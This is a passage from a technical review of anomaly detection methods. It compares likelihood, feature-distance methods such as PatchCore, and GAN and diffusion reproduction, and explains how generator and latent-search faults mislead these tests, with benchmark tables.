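Better generators have not removed the paradox for pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. When they trained a diffusion model on features from a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, the CIFAR-10 images had the higher likelihoods. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses features instead of pixels, calling pixel density estimates "notoriously unreliable", and combines likelihoods from the features of several networks.

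Likelihood does best on tables of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a simple flow against 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection. The flow had the highest average AUC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next best method, and was among the top two on 40 per cent of the datasets. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUC on the same datasets, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

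Kim and colleagues counted a result as a case of the paradox only if most other detectors beat the flow by more than a trivial margin. On the *yeast* dataset, the flow's AUC was below 0.5, but so were those of most other detectors, so they classed the dataset as hard instead. The flow is still of little use on *yeast*, but the overall result is good. Kim and colleagues attribute it to tables having fewer measurements than images, usually under 100, and to those measurements being less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels.

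### Comparing a sample with stored normal ones

Feature-distance methods need no density and no generator. The best known is PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It uses a network that has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and never trains it further. It works as follows:

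1. Run each normal image through the network and take the features from its middle layers. These describe the image patch by patch.
2. Average the features of each patch with those of its neighbours, so that they also describe the patch's surroundings, and store the results in a memory bank.
3. Thin out the bank to save time and memory.
4. For a test image, find the nearest stored patch to each of its patches. The largest of these distances, with an adjustment for how unusual the matching stored patch is, gives the anomaly score. The distances for all the patches form a map of the defect.

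Roth and colleagues chose the middle layers because the last ones are specialised for ImageNet's categories and lose small details. Using the largest distance means that one bad patch is enough to flag a product, whereas an average over the whole image could hide a scratch.

In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each image yields 784 patches, so the bank for a product with 200 to 300 normal images needs about 200,000 entries. PatchCore shrinks the bank to a subset chosen so that no original patch is far from its nearest kept entry. If four patches had the one-dimensional features 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and the bank had room for two, this rule would keep the 5 and one of the others. A random choice would drop the 5 half the time, and the detector would then raise a false alarm at every normal part with that feature.

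The memory bank plays the role that the generator's range plays in the reproduction test. It contains only patches from normal images, so it has no unused codes that might produce an anomaly, and comparing a test patch exactly with every entry avoids search error. The bank can still fail to cover some normal patches. The 2026 paper builds on PatchCore by correcting the bank with human help, and finds that correction helps in cases that can be predicted from how thinly the bank samples a product's normal patches.

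Exclusion can also fail when a normal-looking patch is in the wrong place. PatchCore compares a patch with stored patches from anywhere in the image, which makes it less sensitive to how the product is positioned, but a misplaced patch may then closely match a stored one. If a screw is missing and the bare metal left behind looks like bare metal elsewhere on the product, PatchCore can detect the fault only from the patches' surroundings.

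### What the features borrow, and what they miss

PatchCore doesn't train on anomalies, or on the product at all. Its features were learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs of other things. They already distinguish textures, edges and shapes that a model trained on 200 pictures of bottles would have to learn from scratch. This advantage is useful in a factory, and it is fair because ImageNet has no examples of the factory's defects.

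Using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet is more questionable for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet's categories also include dogs, cats, ships and trucks. The network has already learned from labels to separate the classes that the test treats as normal and abnormal. A high score from it is therefore less surprising than the same score from a model trained from scratch.

The choice of network matters more than the choice between likelihood and distance. Ding and colleagues used ImageNet as the normal data and four other image collections as anomalies. They compared the likelihood from a diffusion model with the distance to the nearest stored features, for three networks that had learned without labels:

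| Network | Average AUC, likelihood | Average AUC, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |

MAE and DINO share an architecture and training images, so the difference of about 0.2 must come mainly from how they learned. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and a network can do that well without grouping images by what they show. With MAE's features, both scores did worse than guessing on one of the four collections.

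Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being far away in feature space is not the same as coming from another distribution. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the anomalies. The network didn't need to learn features that separate cats from dogs, so the two overlapped in feature space, and a standard distance measure detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537.

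More training data did not remove the problem. With four networks trained on ImageNet, even a classifier that learned from the anomalies couldn't fully separate the features of the harder ones from those of normal data. The group also found that most features are irrelevant to any particular anomaly and only add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUC by more than 0.10 on average, but finding them required anomalies, and the best directions for one kind of anomaly made detection of other kinds worse.

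This criticism applies mainly to classifiers trained on the normal data, and PatchCore doesn't use one. But part of it still applies to PatchCore, because any fixed set of features ignores some differences, and someone with only normal data can't check whether those differences matter.

### Comparisons on CIFAR-10 and MVTec-AD

Yamaç and colleagues collected average AUCs for the one-class protocol on CIFAR-10. None of these methods uses outside images:

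| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.583 |
| Memory autoencoder | 0.585 |
| AnoGAN | 0.618 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.648 |
| OCGAN | 0.656 |
| Plain autoencoder, same network as the next row | 0.690 |
| Yamaç and colleagues' full method | 0.717 |

Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal samples close to a single point and scores a new sample by its distance from that point. Neither step involves reproducing the sample.

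The full method's lead is smaller than it looks. Yamaç and colleagues used anomalies to pick the best version of each network, as they did on their other standard benchmarks. The AnoGAN figure matches the one in an earlier publication, so it probably didn't benefit from this selection. Their own plain autoencoder beat all the older methods in the table, and push-pull training with the second stage added only 0.028 to its score. Results for single classes ranged from 0.600 for birds to 0.833 for ships.

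Kim, Phee and Yoon tested several detectors on features that a pretrained network had extracted from the same kinds of images:

| Detector applied to pretrained features | CIFAR-10 | MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.910 | 0.754 |
| MCM, which hides some values and reproduces them from the rest | 0.938 | 0.841 |
| Flow likelihood | 0.953 | 0.910 |

ADBench divides the CIFAR-10 data differently, so small differences between the two tables are not meaningful. But this difference in protocol is unlikely to explain Deep SVDD's rise from 0.648 to 0.910 when it works on pretrained features. MCM, a reproduction method, does better on these features than Deep SVDD and almost as well as the flow. Most of the gap on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the features rather than the criterion. Graham and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added LPIPS, which compares pretrained features,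 to their diffusion detector.

Improving on pixel comparison does not require outside data. Golan and El-Yaniv reached 0.860 on CIFAR-10 with a classifier trained only on normal images to recognise how each image has been rotated or shifted.

On MVTec-AD, PatchCore reached an AUC of up to 0.996 in 2021, and Roth and colleagues report that its error was less than half that of the next best method. The flow in the table reached 0.910, probably because it used one set of features for the whole image, in which a small defect is easily lost. Ruff and colleagues' autoencoders, which compared pixels, had done worse than guessing on zippers.

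Modified forms of reproduction have since caught up on this benchmark. SurvAD and Dinomaly with its added filter both scored above 0.99 in Zhang's comparison. Dinomaly reproduces the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels, and SurvAD relies partly on its second network. Because these scores are so close to 1, MVTec-AD can no longer show which criterion is better for deciding whether a product is faulty.

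### Where reproduction still has an advantage

Pretrained features help only if they differ between normal and anomalous images. When Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that use such features on photographs of house numbers, with one digit as the normal class, none scored above 0.584. Features learned from photographs of objects apparently carry little information about which digit an image shows. Yamaç and colleagues' reproduction method averaged 0.994 on MNIST. The comparison is rough, because handwritten digits on a plain background are much easier than photographs of house numbers, but it suggests that a model trained on the task itself can be the safer choice when the task is unlike ImageNet.

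On simple greyscale images, reproduction also compares well with detectors trained without outside data. Yamaç and colleagues' method averaged 0.949 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.935 for Golan and El-Yaniv's classifier. On CIFAR-100 photographs the classifier did better, with 0.787 against 0.689.

Faults in image quality are another plausible case, because networks that recognise objects usually learn to disregard faults such as blur, which don't change what the object is. Across Yamaç and colleagues' 16 tests with degraded photographs, the average AUC was 0.941 for their full method and 0.504 for a plain autoencoder. However, the experiment included no feature-distance method, so it shows only that reproduction can work here, not that it works better.

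There is often no pretrained network for measurements such as patient records. On the heart records, Yamaç and colleagues' method had about twice the F1 of Deep SVDD. But a flow doesn't need outside data either, and given the results on 47 tabular datasets, likelihood is probably the first criterion to try on a table.

Reproduction also shows an inspector or a doctor a supposedly normal version of the same object, which is useful as long as the model has removed the anomaly and left the rest unchanged. A flow's likelihood, by contrast, is a single number. PatchCore's map, which is a grid of 28 by 28 patches in the 2026 version, shows where a part is unusual but not what should have been there.

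## How faults in the generator mislead the test

Faults in the generator limit how normal a reproduction can be. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that an ideal GAN matches the distribution of its training data exactly. But trained generators leave out some kinds of normal sample, produce images that fall between two kinds and belong to neither, and can learn anomalies from a training set that contains them.

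### Missing kinds of normal sample

Normal data often fall into clusters, which the GAN literature calls modes. Mode dropping means the generator fails to produce one or more of them. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which the generator produces little more than one kind of sample.

Haloui and colleagues attribute their GAN's collapse onto one of seven clusters to the training objective. A generator that produces one kind of convincing sample can keep fooling the discriminator with more of the same, so training does little to make it produce anything else. Looking at the images doesn't reveal the problem, because each one may look excellent.

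The objective penalises omissions, but only weakly if the omitted samples are rare. Suppose one kind of sample makes up 1 per cent of the normal data, and the generator omits it but matches the rest. With the best possible discriminator, Goodfellow's objective rises from its minimum of −1.386 to −1.379. It would be 0 if the generator's output had nothing in common with the data, so the omission raises the objective by only half a per cent of its full range.

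*MIM-Based GAN* (2020) makes the same point about anomaly detection and proposes an objective that gives rare events more weight. This objective might also give more weight to any anomalies in the training set.

### What the scene generators left out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for omissions in GANs trained on photographs of rooms and churches. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes of object, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They then compared how many pixels each class covered, and summarised the differences in one number:

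$$\|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the average pixel counts in generated and training images. The matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the counts vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero if the averages match and the matrices match.

| Images compared with real bedrooms | Difference |
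|---|---|
| Other real bedrooms | 5.57 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN | 428.4 |

Haloui and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN to avoid mode collapse, but in this comparison a Wasserstein GAN came last, generating too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN generated about the right number of these but too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches left out many people, cars and fences. Rarity doesn't fully explain this, because people are more common than fountains in the church photographs. Bau and colleagues think a GAN can skip classes that are too hard to generate.

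These statistics don't show whether the generator can reproduce a particular photograph. An ordinary latent search couldn't settle that, because on the 15-layer Progressive GAN it failed even for images that the generator had made itself. Bau and colleagues therefore searched for the output of an early layer instead of the latent code. They write the generator as

$$G(z) = G_f(r), \qquad r = g_n(\cdots g_1(z)),$$

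where $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the early layers and $G_f$ is the rest of the network. Every image that $G$ can produce, $G_f$ can produce too, because $r$ is free to take values that no code $z$ would give. If $G_f$ can't reproduce a photograph, neither can $G$. The method, called layer inversion, has three steps:

1. Train an encoder, one layer at a time, to reverse the generator, and use it to make a first guess at $z$.
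2. Run this guess through the early layers to get a starting value for $r$.
3. Adjust $r$ to bring the output closer to the photograph, with a penalty for moving far from what the early layers would produce.

On generated images, the search recovered the original with over 99 per cent accuracy, so Bau and colleagues conclude that large differences on real photographs are unlikely to come from the search.

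The generators left large human figures and fences out of the reproductions, as if they had never been in the scene. The researchers had expected the generators to draw the difficult objects badly instead. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

A generator that omits a type of object found in the normal data is especially misleading in anomaly detection. If the normal data include churches with people in front of them and the generator leaves out the people, the residual will show a person-shaped region against a well-reproduced background, just as it should for a real anomaly. The false alarms will keep falling on the same kind of normal sample, but they may barely lower the AUC. If 1 per cent of normal samples outscore every anomaly and the ranking is otherwise perfect, the AUC is still 0.99.

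The evidence that the generator is at fault is strong but not conclusive. As in Bora and colleagues' test, the search may work less well on photographs than on generated images, and the penalty in the third step could keep it from finding a good match. Abdal and colleagues' face generator reproduced cats, but their bedroom and car generators were much less versatile, so the range of images a generator can produce seems to depend heavily on its training data.

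### Bridges between clusters

A generator that covers every cluster has a different problem if the clusters are separate, because it also produces samples between them. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) explain why in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*. A continuous function can't turn a connected set into a disconnected one. The usual latent space is connected and a neural network is continuous, so the generator's range is connected too. It can avoid producing samples between clusters only by missing a cluster.

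In their simplest example, every normal sample is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the codes are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A perfect generator would jump from −2 to 2 at some code, which a continuous network can't do. Suppose it gives −2 for codes below −0.1 and 2 for codes above 0.1, and rises in a straight line between them. One code in ten then produces a sample between −2 and 2. A steeper line would make such samples rarer, but some code would still produce 0.

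The alternative is to give up the cluster at −2 and always produce 2. With a perfect search, the two generators give these scores:

| Sample | Score, both clusters and a bridge | Score, one cluster dropped |
|---|---|---|
| −2, normal | 0 | 4 |
| 2, normal | 0 | 0 |
| 0, anomaly | 0 | 2 |
| 5, anomaly | 3 | 3 |

For anomalies at 0, both generators give an AUC of 0.5. The generator with the bridge reproduces these anomalies as well as it does normal samples, while the other gives half of the normal samples a higher score than the anomalies. Anomalies at 5 lie beyond the bridge, so the first generator detects them perfectly, but the second still gives an AUC of 0.5.

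In one dimension, the generator's bridge between clusters on either side of 0 has to pass through 0. In an image space it can take many routes, so an anomaly between two clusters may not lie on it. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a GAN on four separate line segments, and in all five runs it joined them without crossing the middle. Another GAN, which they trained on 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms, produced some images that combined a face with a bedroom.

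Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculate how many bad samples a bridge must produce. Let $L$ be the generator's Lipschitz constant, a limit on its steepness: moving the code by one unit changes the sample by at most $L$. If the codes follow a Gaussian and the generator samples equally from two equally common clusters a distance $D$ apart, its precision $\alpha$, the share of generated samples that belong to the normal data, satisfies

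$$\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)\bigr]^2\right) \le 1,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard Gaussian falls with probability $p$. If $L$ is ten times $D$, at least 4 per cent of the samples miss both clusters. If $L$ equals $D$, at least 36 per cent do. More clusters make this worse, and in an artificial test with 25 widely spaced clusters, precision came close to zero.

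A Wasserstein GAN trained on all ten MNIST digits had a precision of 91.2 per cent. Some of its samples looked like both a 0 and a 6. Tanielian and colleagues noticed that such images come from codes where the generator is steepest, because its output has to change quickly from one digit to another. Discarding the steepest 20 per cent of samples raised precision to 93.3 per cent but lowered recall, the share of real digits the generator can produce, from 93.7 to 91.8 per cent. A detector that excluded these codes would probably miss fewer anomalies but raise more false alarms.

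Another solution is to train several generators, one for each cluster. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proposes both this and breaking up the latent space. The right number of generators is usually unknown, so Khayatkhoei and colleagues start with more than they need and let training reduce the use of the redundant ones to almost nothing. Their version produced faces and bedrooms without the hybrids. When they used every generator equally often, the redundant ones produced images that were neither faces nor bedrooms.

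Their argument assumes that the clusters are separate. They note that some 4s and 9s in MNIST overlap, and they leave checking other datasets to later work. A detector for a single kind of product may be trained on data with no gaps between clusters.

### A penalty that can remove rare normal samples

Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection*, try to keep the generator away from abnormal samples by giving the discriminator random noise as extra examples of fakes. If $q$ is the distribution of the normal data and $t$ that of the noise, the ideal generator has the distribution

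$$p = \max(0,\; \beta q - t),$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 1 and 2 that makes the total probability one. This removes regions where normal data are sparse compared with the noise, and those regions can include rare normal samples as well as anomalies.

Suppose samples come in four kinds. Ninety per cent of normal samples are of one kind, 10 per cent are of another, and the noise is spread evenly over all four. Then $\beta$ is 1.39. The common kind gets a probability of 1.39 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 1. For the rare kind, 1.39 × 0.1 − 0.25 is negative, so the generator never produces it.

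Random noise hardly ever resembles a photograph, so the effect on images is probably much weaker. In the comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, the method had an F1 of 54.1 per cent on the Arrhythmia patient records, against 51.5 for ALAD, the most closely related detector. The result also describes an ideal generator, and a continuous network would still have to bridge the gaps.

### Diffusion models also fill gaps

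In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. A small share of the samples it generated fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data.

The model learns which direction to move a noisy sample to make it more probable. When little noise is left, this direction should reverse abruptly halfway between two clusters. The network learns a smoother change, so the pull toward either cluster is too weak near the midpoint and some samples stay there. More training data reduced the number of these samples, and so did moving one cluster from 3 to 4, which widened the gap. With a GAN, by contrast, a wider gap means more bad samples if the limit on steepness stays the same.

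Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and it sometimes drew the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands drew some with extra or missing fingers. A detector that adds noise to samples and then restores them might therefore leave an extra finger in place, although Aithal and colleagues didn't test this.

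They could recognise many of the bad samples because the model's estimate of the final image varied unusually widely during the last denoising steps. On their artificial datasets, filtering on this variation removed over 95 per cent of the bad samples and kept 96 per cent of the good ones.

Giving the model information about the clusters also helps. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025), an ordinary diffusion model fitted the data less well as the number of clusters rose from 9 to 900, but a model that also received cluster labels fitted well throughout, even when the labels came from a simple clustering method. Making the network smoother is likely to do harm. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) argues that diffusion and flow-matching models need extreme stretching near the final steps to separate clusters,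 and that restricting this stretching too much leads to mode collapse.

### Too little capacity: meet preference

A model can also lose normal detail because its latent code is too short. Yamaç and colleagues call one form of this *meet preference*. The meet is the set of directions of variation that all kinds of normal sample share. A model with too little capacity may keep these directions and discard the ones specific to each kind.

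They prove this for linear autoencoders under simplifying assumptions. Suppose there are $M$ equally common kinds of sample. All of them vary along the shared directions with variance $\sigma_W^2$, and each kind also varies along directions of its own with variance $\sigma_C^2$. All these directions are at right angles, and every average is zero. In the pooled data, a direction that only one kind uses has a variance of just $\sigma_C^2/M$, because the other kinds don't vary along it. The best linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance, so it keeps the shared ones first if

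$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}.$$

Suppose three kinds of product share one measurement with a variance of 1, and each kind also has its own measurement with a variance of 2. For a single kind, a one-number code would keep that kind's own measurement. When all three are combined, the variance of each specific measurement falls to 0.67, so the code keeps the shared one.

A normal product with a shared value of 0.5 and a specific value of 1.4 then has a squared error of 1.96, because the model loses the specific value. An anomaly that combines values of 0.3 from two different kinds has an error of only 0.18. If those values were 2 instead of 0.3, the error would be 8 and the detector would flag the anomaly. Because the effect on the AUC depends on the anomalies, Yamaç and colleagues claim only that the model loses normal detail.

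They also tested a linear autoencoder with a one-number code on normal samples from two lines. Its average error was 1.386 on normal samples and 1.435 on anomalies, and the AUC was 0.422. Because the lines have no direction in common, this result is an example of too little capacity, not of meet preference. Their improvement on MNIST with a longer code is consistent with meet preference, but also with any other explanation based on too little capacity.

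### Anomalies in the training set

Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data*, object that someone must check the training set to ensure it is perfectly clean. They used f-AnoGAN, the version of AnoGAN with an encoder, to measure what happens when nobody checks.

In the main test, the normal samples were microscope images of living cells, and the anomalies were bubbles and other debris. The training set contained about 526,000 cell images, either alone or with about 10,700 debris images added (2 per cent of the total). Another test used the cars in CIFAR-10 as the normal class.

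As a remedy, they train the encoder together with the generator. In their experiments, this placed the codes of anomalies closer to the origin than those of normal samples. The score combines the residual with the code's distance from the origin.

| Score | Cells, clean | Cells, 2% anomalies | Cars, clean | Cars, 2% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN, original score | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
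| f-AnoGAN, residual after adjusting contrast | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Joint training, adjusted residual only | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Joint training, distance from origin only | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Joint training, both | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Contamination lowered f-AnoGAN's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03 on these scores. The original score was already worse than guessing with clean data, so there was little accuracy to lose. With the 256 normal images and 256 anomalies in the cell test, an AUC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a drop this small could be chance.

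Joint training worked well on cells but lost 0.08 on cars. This was a larger loss than f-AnoGAN's, but joint training remained the better detector. Most of the loss came from the distance from the origin, which has a weight of 0.95 in the combined score. The reproduction test itself lost less, but it was much less accurate.

Mode dropping may be one reason contamination did so little damage. A generator that tends to ignore rare kinds of sample may also ignore anomalies that make up 2 per cent of its training set. If so, a generator that covered rare normal samples better would be more vulnerable to contamination.

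### What held-out normal data can reveal

Someone with only normal data can still find some of these faults before using a detector. The simplest check is to score normal samples that the model hasn't trained on and look at the ones with the highest scores. If these have something in common, such as a person in the picture, the generator has probably dropped that kind of sample. The held-out set has to be large enough to contain the missing kind. A set of 300 samples has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of a kind that makes up 1 per cent of the normal data. For a kind that makes up one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 samples.

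A high score could also come from a failed search. Running the search on images the generator made, as Bau and colleagues did, helps separate the two explanations. Too little capacity is easier to recognise, because the error is also high on the training samples and falls when the code gets longer.

The scores of normal samples can all be excellent even when the generator has bridges. Finding bridges requires drawing samples from the generator and comparing them with real ones. Under the precision measure that Tanielian and colleagues used, a generated sample passes if it is at least as close to some real sample as that real sample's $k$-th nearest real neighbour is. Random draws can still miss a rare bridge. If one code in 10,000 produces an abnormal image, 1,000 draws will contain none about 90 per cent of the time.

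Contamination of the training data is the hardest fault to detect with held-out samples. Samples from the same unchecked pool contain the same kinds of anomaly, and a generator that has learned those anomalies will give them low anomaly scores. A carefully cleaned held-out set doesn't help much either, because a generator that has learned the anomalies can still reproduce normal samples well. Someone who can recognise an anomaly on sight has to inspect the training data or a large sample of generated images.

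## How faults in the search for a latent code mislead the test

A detector can flag a normal sample even when its generator can produce that sample exactly, because the search may have stopped at the wrong code.

### A loss with two valleys

A gradient search stalls at a local minimum, a code that gives a better match than all its neighbours. A much better code may exist elsewhere, but the search would have to pass through worse ones to reach it.

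Suppose that images have two pixels and codes run from 0 to 2.5. As the code rises from 0 to 1, the image moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0). It then moves across to (0.5, 0) at code 1.5 and up to (0.5, 1) at code 2.5, so the range has the shape of a U. The sample (0.5, 0.9) is normal, and the code 2.4 reproduces it perfectly. The loss is again the sum of the absolute pixel differences:

| Code | Image | Loss for the sample (0.5, 0.9) |
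|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0, 0.9) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | (0, 0) | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| 2.4 | (0.5, 0.9) | 0 |

The loss has a valley at 0.1 and a deeper one at 2.4, with a ridge between them at 1.0. A search that starts at 0.6 and moves by 0.1 per step reaches 0.1 after five steps and stays there, however long it runs. A search that starts at 1.1 reaches the perfect match at 2.4 after 13 steps, but if it stops after five, it ends at 1.6 with a loss of 0.8. Extra steps therefore help only if the search is in the right valley; otherwise it has to restart from a different point.

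The point (0.25, 0.9) is an anomaly halfway between the two arms of the U, and it scores 0.25 whichever valley the search ends in. A normal sample whose search ended in the wrong valley scores 0.5. Any threshold low enough to catch the anomaly also flags this normal sample.

During a search, some of the numbers in a latent code can get stuck while the rest go on improving. *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports this for a generator whose codes had 100 numbers, each between −1 and 1. In failed searches, some numbers had stuck at one of these limits. The remedy was to replace any number that crossed a limit with a new random value. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) extends the idea to codes drawn from a bell curve. The numbers in these codes have no fixed limits but can still get stuck after an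 unlucky start.

### What restarts and extra steps achieve

In the U-shaped example, 40 per cent of random starts fall on the wrong side of the ridge. If the detector runs several searches and keeps the best result, it fails only when every start is bad. With five starts, the chance of this is $0.4^5$, or about 1 per cent. ADGAN instead averages the losses from its 64 starts, so failed searches still raise its score.

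Real searches can fail much more often. In *Gradient-based deterministic inversion of geophysical data with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Laloy, Linde and colleagues (2018) used a generator of underground channel patterns. Only 37 per cent of their gradient searches recovered images that the generator itself had made. In a harder task, the searches had only 576 simulated radar measurements of the pattern to match, and 13 per cent succeeded within 10,000 iterations. A global search, which explores the latent space more widely, succeeded every time but needed far more computation.

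At a success rate of 37 per cent, seven independent starts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 13 per cent, it takes 22 starts. These figures assume that every target is equally easy to find, but Laloy and colleagues found that success also depended on the target. For some normal samples, the search may therefore fail from nearly every start, and a detector would flag them repeatedly. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores*, Lüer, Weber and colleagues (2023) expect multiple starts to reduce the search error only slightly.

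A better starting point can save some of this work. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) describes a search that generates about 500 images, starts from the code of the one closest to the target, and runs for 500 to 750 steps. After about four repeats, the search could usually recover the generator's own images. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) also recommends trying several starts, and cites experiments in which gradient-free methods worked best on difficult photographs, such as those of cars.

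Searching for a latent code takes time for every test sample. Some detectors still do it; for example, *Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems* (2026) uses AnoGAN's two-part loss and 300 search steps for each window of electricity readings. Most GAN detectors since AnoGAN instead train an encoder to produce the code in one pass.

### f-AnoGAN: an encoder for a fixed generator

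f-AnoGAN keeps AnoGAN's general approach but uses a Wasserstein GAN and replaces the search with an encoder. As the code published by Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f AnoGAN*, shows, training has two stages:

1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on normal images, then freeze the generator and the discriminator.
2. Train an encoder $E$ on normal images, so that the frozen generator turns the code $E(x)$ back into something close to $x$.

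*AutoQC-Bench* gives the encoder's loss as the average over normal images of

$$\frac{1}{n}\|x-G(E(x))\|^2+\frac{\kappa}{n_d}\|f(x)-f(G(E(x)))\|^2.$$

The first term compares the $n$ pixels of the image with those of its reproduction. The second, weighted by $\kappa$, compares $n_d$ features from a middle layer of the discriminator. At test time, the generator turns the encoder's code into an image, and the score again combines pixel and feature differences.

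Another option is to draw a code, generate an image from it and train the encoder to recover the code, so that the right answer is known exactly. But in a summary of the f-AnoGAN paper, iamseungjun (2020) points out that such an encoder never receives a real image during training and reproduces even normal images with limited accuracy. Training on pixel differences alone sometimes leads to unrealistic images. *Unsupervised Detection of Lung Nodules in Chest Radiography Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) proposes combining the code comparison with the pixel and feature losses.

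Haloui and colleagues also trained their encoder after the GAN, using only pixel differences. They treated each MNIST digit in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. The area ranged from 0.51 to 0.97, and for every digit it was higher than the published result for a GAN whose encoder was trained alongside it. Their detector also used a different kind of GAN, so the order of training may not explain the difference.

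### ALAD: training the encoder and generator together

Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, trained the encoder and the generator at the same time. Their method, ALAD, uses three discriminators, each of which compares pairs:

- One receives either a real image with the code that the encoder gives it, or a random code with the image that the generator makes from it. Training makes the two kinds of pair hard to tell apart.
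- Another distinguishes the pair $(x, x)$ from $(x, G(E(x)))$, which pushes the reproduction of a normal image towards the image itself.
- The last distinguishes $(z, z)$ from $(z, E(G(z)))$, which pushes the encoder to recover the code of a generated image.

In theory, the first discriminator is enough, because at the optimum the encoder and generator reverse each other. Training may not reach this optimum, and the generator can then reconstruct a normal image as a different normal image. The other two discriminators add what Zenati and colleagues call cycle consistency, which means that going from image to code and back, or from code to image and back, should end at the starting point.

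Their tests only partly support the last constraint. On house numbers, adding it to the basic model raised the average AUC from 0.519 to 0.529, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the AUC from 0.570 to 0.536. Limiting how steeply the networks can respond to their inputs helped more, with AUCs of 0.551 and 0.599. Using both changes gave the highest AUCs, 0.575 and 0.607.

### GANomaly: comparing two codes

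*GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) compares codes instead of images. An encoder compresses the sample $x$ to a code $z$, and a decoder produces the reproduction $\hat x$. A second encoder, with its own weights, compresses $\hat x$ to another code $\hat z$. The anomaly score is the sum of the absolute differences between $z$ and $\hat z$.

All these networks train on normal images only. The training loss combines pixel differences, discriminator features and the difference between the two codes. Akcay and colleagues expected the first encoder to register an abnormality that the decoder can't draw, so the reproduction and the second code would both lack it.

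Suppose the first encoder gives an X-ray of an ordinary bag the code (1, 2), and the same bag with a gun the code (1, 3). If the decoder leaves out the gun, the second code is (1, 2) and the score is 1. But if the first encoder's code doesn't reflect the gun, the first and second codes are both (1, 2) and the score is zero, even though the gun is missing from the reproduction. Training on ordinary bags does not push the first encoder to represent guns in its code.

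Comparing codes can also catch anomalies that comparing images would miss. When Akcay and colleagues trained their network on every digit except 2, it could still reproduce 2s. They report that the difference between the codes was still informative enough to detect the 2s.

### Speed and accuracy without a search

Both groups compared their detectors with AnoGAN. The times are in milliseconds, and only times in the same row are comparable:

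| Test | AnoGAN time | Encoder method time | AnoGAN AUC | Encoder method AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD, house numbers | 10,496 | 10.5 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| ALAD, CIFAR-10 | 10,774 | 10.5 | 0.595 | 0.607 |
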